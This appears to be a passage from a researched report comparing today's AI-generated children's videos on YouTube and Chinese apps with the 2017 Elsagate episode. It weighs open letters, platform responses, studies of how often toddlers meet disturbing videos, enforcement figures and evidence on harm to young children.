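More than 200 organisations and experts signed an open letter to Mohan and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Fairplay published in April 2026. Gioino (2026), in *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*, reports that the signatories included over 135 organisations, among them the American Federation of Teachers, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. They wanted YouTube to:

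- label all AI-generated content clearly
- ban it from YouTube Kids, and ban AI-generated videos "made for kids" from the main site
- stop recommending AI-generated content to anyone under 18
- give parents a control for AI-generated content, off by default
- end all investment in AI-generated content for children.

YouTube replied that YouTube Kids already limits AI-generated content to a small set of high-quality channels and lets parents block channels. It confirmed that it was developing AI labels for the app but gave no date. It also said that the 15 channels named in the Times investigation were not on YouTube Kids, and that it had removed the videos that broke its child safety rules.

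This reply is mainly about the app, but some of the strongest evidence, including the Times's CoComelon session, is about Shorts on the main site. Rachel Franz of Fairplay objected that YouTube was acting on the channels journalists had named but not on the rest of the problem.

The letter's claim about money is weaker. Fairplay says top AI slop channels for children have earned over $4.25 million a year, but that figure matches Kapwing's rough estimate for one channel, Bandar Apna Dost.

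A complete ban would be simpler to explain than a quality standard, but YouTube would still have to detect AI in unlabelled cartoons. A ban would also remove carefully made AI songs while leaving bad human-made videos in place. Fairplay argues for a ban anyway, on the grounds that small children are still learning what the real world looks like and that even adults recognise AI-generated content only about half the time.

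### Human creators caught by the rules

People who make videos without AI can lose out too. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports complaints from owners of "faceless" channels, whose makers never appear on screen. They believe that YouTube's ranking system now favours hosts who show their faces. If so, it penalises a human-made documentary with a voiceover but might not penalise a video with an AI-generated presenter. The complaints don't show how common the problem is.

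The rule against templates poses a similar risk to human performers such as Bounce Patrol, who reused popular keywords in their titles. YouTube allows videos to follow a similar pattern if their substance varies. Small children often like repetition, so a reviewer has to decide whether a fifth version of a counting song differs enough from the fourth. Companies that share templates and upload schedules across several channels face another risk, because a system that looks for coordination could mistake them for spammers.

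When a platform removes a channel by mistake, careful producers lose more than careless ones. An operator who spent $600 on a channel can start again, but a channel with 100 conventionally animated shorts, at $1,000 each, cost $100,000 to make. The owner may keep the files but lose the audience. According to Fstoppers, even a successful appeal doesn't restore the subscribers and views lost while the channel was offline.

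### Removing videos or changing the metric

Terminations reduce the number of videos competing for a place in the feed, but the ranking system still chooses the highest-scoring one left. In the earlier model of human and AI videos, if YouTube removed AI videos at random, cutting their number from 10,000 to 1,000, the value of the top-ranked video would rise from 1.44 to 1.69. Cutting the number from one million to 100,000 would lower it from 1.48 to 1.31, because the larger pool contains a few very good videos. Removing the worst videos first would work better than removing them at random.

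In the same model, adding satisfaction to the ranking helped viewers more than removing all 10,000 AI videos would.

Few of YouTube's measures change what its recommendation system maximises. The pay rules come closest, especially the quality standards for children's channels and the category of unsatisfying content, because they make a producer's income depend on a reviewer's judgement as well as on views. A video that fails these tests earns less, but the system can still recommend it. Ranking videos by survey answers would change the metric, but Digital Watch describes the surveys as another way to detect slop. Fairplay's demand that YouTube stop recommending AI-generated content to minors would change what children see without measuring the value of the videos. Deezer similarly excludes AI-generated songs from its recommendations.

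### Google's conflicting interests

Google earns money from AI-generated video by selling Veo, one of the leading video generators, and through YouTube, which keeps a share of the advertising revenue from videos in its Partner Program. In his letter, Mohan said that more than a million channels a day used YouTube's own AI tools in December 2025, and he promised creators further tools for making Shorts with an AI likeness of themselves. Google's AI Futures Fund has also invested in Animaj, a studio that uses AI to make children's entertainment. Franz told Fortune that through Animaj, YouTube was "investing in harming babies".

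Its investment in Animaj gives Google a reason to resist a rule that excludes all AI-generated children's video, and to prefer one that separates good AI content from bad. YouTube's position that AI is only a tool fits both that commercial interest and the reasonable view that some AI-generated videos are worth watching. The investment doesn't show that Animaj makes slop, since a studio can use AI and still employ people to write and check its work.

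Constantin also reports concern that Google could use the slop surveys to train its own video models. This might improve the models' output, or only make it harder to recognise as AI-generated.

Advertisers give Google a reason to act against slop. YouTube warns creators that everyone's earnings suffer when advertisers lose trust, and Kapwing notes that brands may not want to appear beside such videos. Pressure from advertisers is strongest when a video could embarrass a brand, as the Elsagate cartoons did. They have less reason to object to a dull AI-generated lullaby, which is unlikely to embarrass anyone, even if a child gets nothing from watching it.

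## Whether the gap is wider than in 2017

Elsagate became a scandal because the worst videos were shocking. Most complaints about AI-generated children's video are instead about the volume of poor material, but many dull videos could widen the proxy–goal gap as much as a few shocking ones. Comparing the two periods requires measuring how often children see the material, how bad each video is, how long it stays online and how much other viewing it displaces.

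### How often a toddler reached a disturbing video

Papadamou and colleagues have the best figures for the earlier wave, but they were still collecting videos in November 2018, a year after the scandal. YouTube had removed many thousands of videos by then, so their figures may understate what children saw in 2017.

The researchers turned titles posted on a Reddit forum about Elsagate into 64 search phrases, such as "frozen elsa spiderman pranks", and added videos from 33 channels that forum users had named. For comparison, they searched for ordinary cartoons and gathered random and popular videos. They then followed YouTube's recommendations up to three steps from each video, collecting about 845,000 videos in total.

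Two of the researchers and a student reviewed each of roughly 5,000 of these videos. They called a video disturbing if it targeted children aged one to five but contained, for example, sexual hints, children hitting each other, horror sounds or frightening scenes such as injections. After they dropped the videos on which all three disagreed, 4,797 remained, 929 of them disturbing. They used this set to train a classifier, a program that sorted the other videos into appropriate and inappropriate.

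They also simulated a toddler's choices with a program that entered a search phrase, picked one of the top ten results at random and followed random recommendations for ten steps. The program repeated this 100 times for each phrase.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Elsagate-related videos they reviewed by hand | 36% disturbing |
| All Elsagate-related videos, by classifier | 1.05% inappropriate |
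| Other children's videos, by classifier | 0.45% inappropriate |
| Walks from Elsagate searches, without the rude words | 3.5% met an inappropriate video |
| Walks from other children's searches | 1.3% met an inappropriate video |

The 36% is high because the researchers looked for bad examples. The classifier's figures are closer to what a child might come across, but it missed many disturbing videos. On the walks it flagged 338 videos, of which about 286 were disturbing. The researchers then checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it had passed as appropriate and found that 1.6%, or about five, were disturbing. If that rate held for the rest, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, roughly ten times as many as it caught.

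Disturbing videos would then have made up about 1.8% of those on the walks, and if they were evenly spread, about 16% of ten-video walks would have included at least one. Because this estimate rests on only five videos, chance alone means the figure could be anywhere from 7% to a third. The 16% would also be lower if disturbing videos clustered together, and some walks began with rude search phrases that few parents would type. Even so, the 3.5% usually quoted from this study is probably too low.

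### Why the newer counts measure something else

Kapwing's 21% and the 40% from The New York Times's CoComelon session are shares of AI-generated videos of any quality, whereas Papadamou and colleagues counted disturbing videos, however they were made. Because the measures differ, dividing 40% by 1% would not show that the problem has grown fortyfold.

None of the feed tests rated what share of their AI-generated videos were disturbing by the older definition. In a feed that is 21% AI-generated, 5% of the AI videos would have to be disturbing to match the classifier's 1.05%, and about 8% to match the corrected 1.8%. In a feed that is 40% AI-generated, the figures are 2.6% and 4.4%. These shares are low enough that AI video alone could plausibly exceed the Elsagate level.

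Shorts further complicate the comparison because a toddler who scrolls for 15 minutes at 30 seconds a video sees 30 videos, three times as many as the simulated toddler clicked through. If 1% of videos were disturbing in both periods, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 10% in the simulated toddler's ten videos and 26% in the 30 Shorts. The switch to Shorts could therefore have led children to see more disturbing videos even without AI, although each one would be shorter.

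Children now often see AI-generated video, which hardly existed in 2017, but these figures don't show whether they see disturbing video more often than they did then.

### Unsafe behaviour and garbled lessons

Sullivan describes "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song", a Jo Jo Funland video that is presented as educational and got almost 50,000 views in five months. Two cartoon children ride in the front of a moving car without seatbelts. In the next scene the girl floats beside the car while the boy sits in what looks like the bonnet, and later both walk down the middle of a road with cars behind them. The lyrics include "Red means stop, and green means right".

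Other videos that Engelbrecht found show a baby swallowing whole grapes, which can choke an infant, and eating honey, which can cause botulism. In another, a teacher eats raw elderberries, which are toxic. The lessons can also be wrong. A video about vowels shows consonants, and a song about the 50 states labels them "Conmecticut", "Oklolodia" and "Ribio Island". Sometimes the mistakes begin only midway through, so a parent who previews the first few seconds will miss them.

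*AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, gives examples of videos that contradict nature rather than safety rules. In a traffic-safety cartoon, a child crossing the road turns into a balloon and floats away. In a ten-second clip, a wolf cub, a tiger cub and a baby goat hatch from eggs.

Journalists and critics chose these examples because they were bad. An important difference from the Elsagate cartoons is that the hazards may be accidental. Whoever drew Peppa Pig at the dentist decided to include the giant syringe, but the maker of the car song may never have noticed the missing seatbelts. Software that generates every scene can add a hazard nobody asked for, and a maker who publishes 46 videos a day has little time to spot it.

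### What experts found in 605 videos

Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more systematic description in *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (AIGC means AI-generated content). They collected 650 videos by hand from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese app RedNote, choosing ones that had both an AI label and a tag such as "children" or "early education". They kept 605, but the exclusions they describe account for only 25 of the 45 they dropped.

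Three specialists in child education listed 26 kinds of risk in six broad categories. Each then independently labelled every video with all the risks that applied, and they discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They had children aged about three to six in mind.

Distorted bodies and wrong ideas about the body were among the most frequent risks. Dangerous behaviour that a child might copy, missing safety cues and confusing logic were also relatively common, while discrimination, sensitive topics and online security risks were much rarer. Video generators are prone to most of the common problems because they often fail to keep a body or a sequence of events consistent from one frame to the next.

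In the paper's tests of automatic reviewing, when Google's Gemini 3 Flash model could name three of the six categories, at least one matched the experts' labels in 91% of the videos. The experts must therefore have found some risk in at least nine out of ten videos, unless a correct verdict of "no risk" also counted as a match.

That does not mean that nine in ten AI-generated children's videos are harmful. The labels describe possible effects on a child, not observed ones, and a cat with two heads counts as a risk. The sample also can't show how common these risks are in what children watch, because it leaves out every video whose maker hid the use of AI and gives a clip that nobody watched as much weight as a popular one.

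It also contains no human-made videos for comparison, and many classic cartoons would probably do badly under the same rules. Papadamou and colleagues treated mild cartoon violence, such as Tom hitting Jerry, as suitable for toddlers. Mi and colleagues have a label for dangerous behaviour that children might imitate, which could well apply to the same scene. To compare how bad videos were in the two periods, one group of reviewers would have to rate both sets by the same rules.

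### Violent cartoons in China

The closest match to Elsagate in the current wave comes from China, where officials and newspapers write about "poison cartoons". *警惕AI技术滥用毒化网络环境* (2026), from the Chongqing news site 华龙网, describes an AI-altered *Peppa Pig* called "Wild Boar Peppa" that keeps the original characters and drawing style but includes jokes about death and distorts the family's relationships. Other videos labeled as early education contain bloody violence.

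In 钛媒体's *被AI“邪典”投喂的一代，儿童动画变成了“毒药”*, a mother named Wang Ying describes letting her daughter, then in kindergarten, search for cartoons about Nezha, a boy hero of Chinese legend. The girl soon came back and said she was frightened. The tablet showed a Nezha with a horrifying face and bloody blades, in a video tagged as educational for ages three to six.

According to the same article, such videos follow a formula of a character children know, an eerie style and outrageous behaviour. Some ask viewers to post three hearts to bring Spider-Man back to life, a kind of engagement bait common on Facebook. Uploaders misspell the characters' names to get past filters. Elsagate also featured familiar characters, misleading tags and violence.

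The Chinese figures measure enforcement, not how common the videos are. On 11 July 2026 the video app Douyin announced action against accounts that used AI to alter classic cartoons, according to 红网's *抖音：部分账号以“儿童动画”“早教启蒙”为名* (2026). The commentary *莫让AI魔改动画成“数字毒饵”* (张, 2026) puts the total at 23,400 items and 1,300 accounts. 钛媒体's article reports that platforms had removed about 400,000 items involving minors in 2026 but had punished only 1,030 accounts, fewer than the 1,300 reported for Douyin alone, so the totals evidently cover different things. 央视新闻's *持续整治“AI魔改” 9月清理违规视频近13000条* (2026) reports the removal of nearly 13,000 AI-altered videos in September, which may not all have been for children.

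China's internet regulator targeted the problem in a four-month campaign. The notice, reproduced in IT之家's *网信办将整治毒动画* (2026), begins its list of problems with cartoons that use AI to spoof classic characters and exaggerate violence and horror. But without a count of all children's videos or their views, neither the notice nor the removals can show how likely a child is to see one of these cartoons.

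GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, found similar AI-made clips, in a bright, Pixar-like style, of cartoon fruit and vegetables tearing one another apart. 404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder to Instagram* describes people who used the video generator Runway to make footage of real murders look like scenes from the *Minions* films. Those videos are worse than Elsagate's in one respect, because Elsagate's injuries were drawn or acted. The cartoon style does not establish that the makers of either kind of clip were aiming at toddlers.

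The worst AI-generated videos are thus at least as bad as the worst of 2017. But the typical one is probably much milder than a typical Elsagate video, judging by the nursery rhymes and lullabies Mintz and Bozzi found.

### How long the videos stay online

Two studies of the earlier wave followed the same 929 disturbing videos. By May 2019, YouTube or the uploaders had removed 20.5% of them. The disturbing videos had been up for 942 days on average, which counts against one explanation Papadamou and colleagues considered, that YouTube had not had time to find the rest.

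When Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues looked for the videos again in mid-2021 for *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022), 58.8% were still available, and YouTube had terminated only 28.5% of the channels that uploaded them. If the videos disappeared at a steady rate over those two and a half years, half would be gone after a little more than three years.

That estimate probably makes YouTube look slower than it was. The 929 videos had survived the removals of 2017, so the sample excludes any that YouTube caught quickly. The two studies' figures for the harmless comparison videos also conflict. Papadamou and colleagues found almost 10% of these offline in 2019, whereas Gkolemi and colleagues found 1,505 of the 1,513 online two years later. Some videos may have come back, or the two teams may have checked differently.

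The evidence for AI-generated video is anecdotal by comparison. The Minions clips gained thousands of views before platforms removed them, according to 404 Media. YouTube terminated several channels after Sullivan's article, but channels that journalists have named are hardly typical. In China, a reporter flagged ten altered cartoons and only one report succeeded, according to 光明网's *早教“魔改”动画泛滥，“儿童标签”当对应更高审核标准* (2026). The platform stopped recommending that video but left it online and searchable.

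Some of these videos are hard for software to detect. 张 (2026) complains in a Guangming Daily commentary, *规范AI动画生产，护佑儿童健康成长*, that uploaders open with harmless pictures to get through review and hide the bad scenes in the middle. The reviewing system that Mi and colleagues built examines 64 evenly spaced frames, or about one every nine seconds in a ten-minute video, so a four-second scene can easily fall between two of them.

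How long each video lasts also matters less when replacements cost almost nothing. If uploaders add ten disturbing videos a day and each stays up for 1,000 days, 10,000 are online at any time, the same number as if they add 1,000 a day and each lasts ten days. A platform could therefore remove videos a hundred times faster than in 2019 without protecting children any better. 钛媒体 gives the example of a popular AI series about unfaithful fruit that disappeared from Chinese platforms, but whose makers could tell the same stories with fast food instead.

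### What the videos displace

At a Brookings webinar, Radesky argued that a glut of poor videos crowds better ones out of the feed, so people who work hard on children's programmes get fewer views. This is plausible because children's viewing time is limited. But measuring the effect would require records of what similar children watched before and after AI video arrived. Public view counts are not enough, because a view of a ten-minute cartoon and a view of a Short represent very different amounts of a child's time.

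The comparison depends on how much worse a minute of disturbing video is for a child than an average minute of AI-generated video. As a rough calculation, suppose a child watches ten six-minute videos a day. In 2018, that child would have spent an average of about 65 seconds a day on disturbing videos at the corrected rate of 1.8%, or about seven seconds at the classifier's own rate of 0.2%. Suppose also that AI-generated videos now take up 10% of viewing time, as in the invented example of a month's uploads given earlier, which comes to six minutes a day. For the two to do equal damage, a minute of disturbing video would have to be between about six and 50 times as bad for the child as an average minute of AI-generated video.

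Some parents would say that a video of Peppa Pig screaming is at least 50 times as bad as a dull lullaby, and for them the gap may have been wider in 2018. Others worry more about the daily six minutes. The calculation also leaves out the poor but harmless videos that already made up much of what children watched in 2018. A child loses something only when an AI-generated lullaby replaces something better than those, such as a good programme or an afternoon of play.

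That loss may also be greater for some children than for others. Radesky told the webinar that children from poorer families, from Black and Hispanic families and from families without good childcare are more likely to watch YouTube regularly, and for longer each day. In an analysis her lab had not yet published, the videos in Black children's YouTube histories had the lowest average quality scores and those in white children's had the highest. She attributes much of the difference to what YouTube recommends rather than to what parents choose. Her lab had not yet checked whether AI-generated video follows the same pattern, though she thought it likely.

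### What is known about harm

The strongest claims about harm are expert opinion. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, told Sullivan that the videos are "toddler AI misinformation at an industrial scale" and could wire a developing brain incorrectly. Engelbrecht argued that a child who gets mixed signals about letters or colours takes longer to learn them, which delays later learning. In 张's Science and Technology Daily article, Rachel Franz of Fairplay said that preschoolers are still working out how balls roll and where animals come from, so they may take impossible events as fact.

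These people know a lot about small children, but some of their claims conflict. The same article quotes a paediatrician as saying that toddlers can't learn from slop. If that's true, they can't learn from it that wolves hatch from eggs either. Perhaps children pick up some things, such as a frightening image or a movement to copy, more readily than facts. One father in 钛媒体's article traced his child's habit of pretending to smash and chop household objects to an AI-generated series about a wooden-club man and a cactus elephant. One family's story can't show how often this happens.

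Radesky also referred to research in which children who watch good educational programmes have better language skills, while those who watch poor ones have a higher risk of behavioural and sleep problems. These are correlations. Parents who have time to choose good programmes may also have more time to talk to their children, and a child who sleeps badly may get more video because the parents are exhausted.

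Experiments avoid this difficulty by assigning children to programmes at random. The closest experiments tested fast or fantastical television. In *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television on Young Children's Executive Function*, Lillard and Peterson (2011) assigned 60 four-year-olds to nine minutes of a fast-paced cartoon, an educational cartoon or drawing. Immediately afterwards, the children who had watched the fast cartoon did worse than both other groups on tests of executive function, the set of skills that includes self-control and working memory.

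Lillard and colleagues reported three further experiments in 2015. In the first, with 160 children aged four and six, scores were lower after either of two fast, fantastical programmes than after a slow, realistic one or free play. In the second, with 60 four-year-olds, a fantastical programme lowered scores just as much when it was educational. The third, with 80 four-year-olds, tested pace and fantasy separately. Impossible events lowered scores whether the programme was fast or slow.

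AI-generated videos are full of impossible events, so they might well have the same effect. But the experiments used professionally made programmes, including an educational one, and give no reason to think AI-generated video is worse than an ordinary fantastical cartoon. They also tested children within minutes of watching, so they can't show whether any effect lasts, and nine minutes in a laboratory is a poor guide to the effects of months of scrolling.

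Neither the specialists Sullivan quotes nor the Brookings panelists cite an experiment in which children watched AI-generated video. The moderator asked Radesky whether anyone had studied why such nonsensical clips appeal to children. She answered from general knowledge about attention, saying that young children regulate it poorly and look at whatever is flashy and new. Her answer explains why the videos could hold a toddler's attention, but not how they affect the child.

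### Poor videos without AI and careful ones with it

Much of what critics dislike about AI-generated children's video predates generative AI. Radesky said her laboratory had always come across vacuous, mesmerising computer-made cartoons. The AI clips she showed at the webinar relied on surprise eggs, sparkles and superficial use of ABCs and colours, as earlier channels had. Franz, a fierce critic of YouTube, told Fortune that AI-generated videos are "really just an escalation" of problems the platform already had.

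Critics who compare AI-generated videos with *Sesame Street* therefore make the change since 2017 look larger than it is. A fairer comparison is with the other videos a toddler would reach through the same feed, many of which were also made without a child's development in mind. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, similarly argued at the webinar that the important difference is whether people design a programme around children or around an algorithm, not whether they use AI. At PBS Kids, staff set learning goals before anyone wrote a script, tested unfinished episodes on children and changed whatever confused them.

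Producers could use AI within that process. Lowenstein suggested using it to adapt stories to a child's reading level, translate them into dozens of languages and make them accessible to children with disabilities. Engelbrecht, who has done much to expose the high-volume channels, uses AI in her own work and worries that a compulsory label would penalise careful makers as well as careless ones. These are mostly plans and individual cases, so they don't show how much of the AI-generated video now reaching children was made with this kind of care.

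There is also unmet demand for good children's programmes. In the Guangming Daily commentary, 张 writes that youth subjects made up only about 5.4% of the Chinese online dramas and films licensed in 2025, and that this shortage has left room for poison cartoons. According to 光明网, the altered cartoons disappear when parents switch on the protected mode that Chinese video apps provide for minors, but many children find so little to watch there that they get bored.
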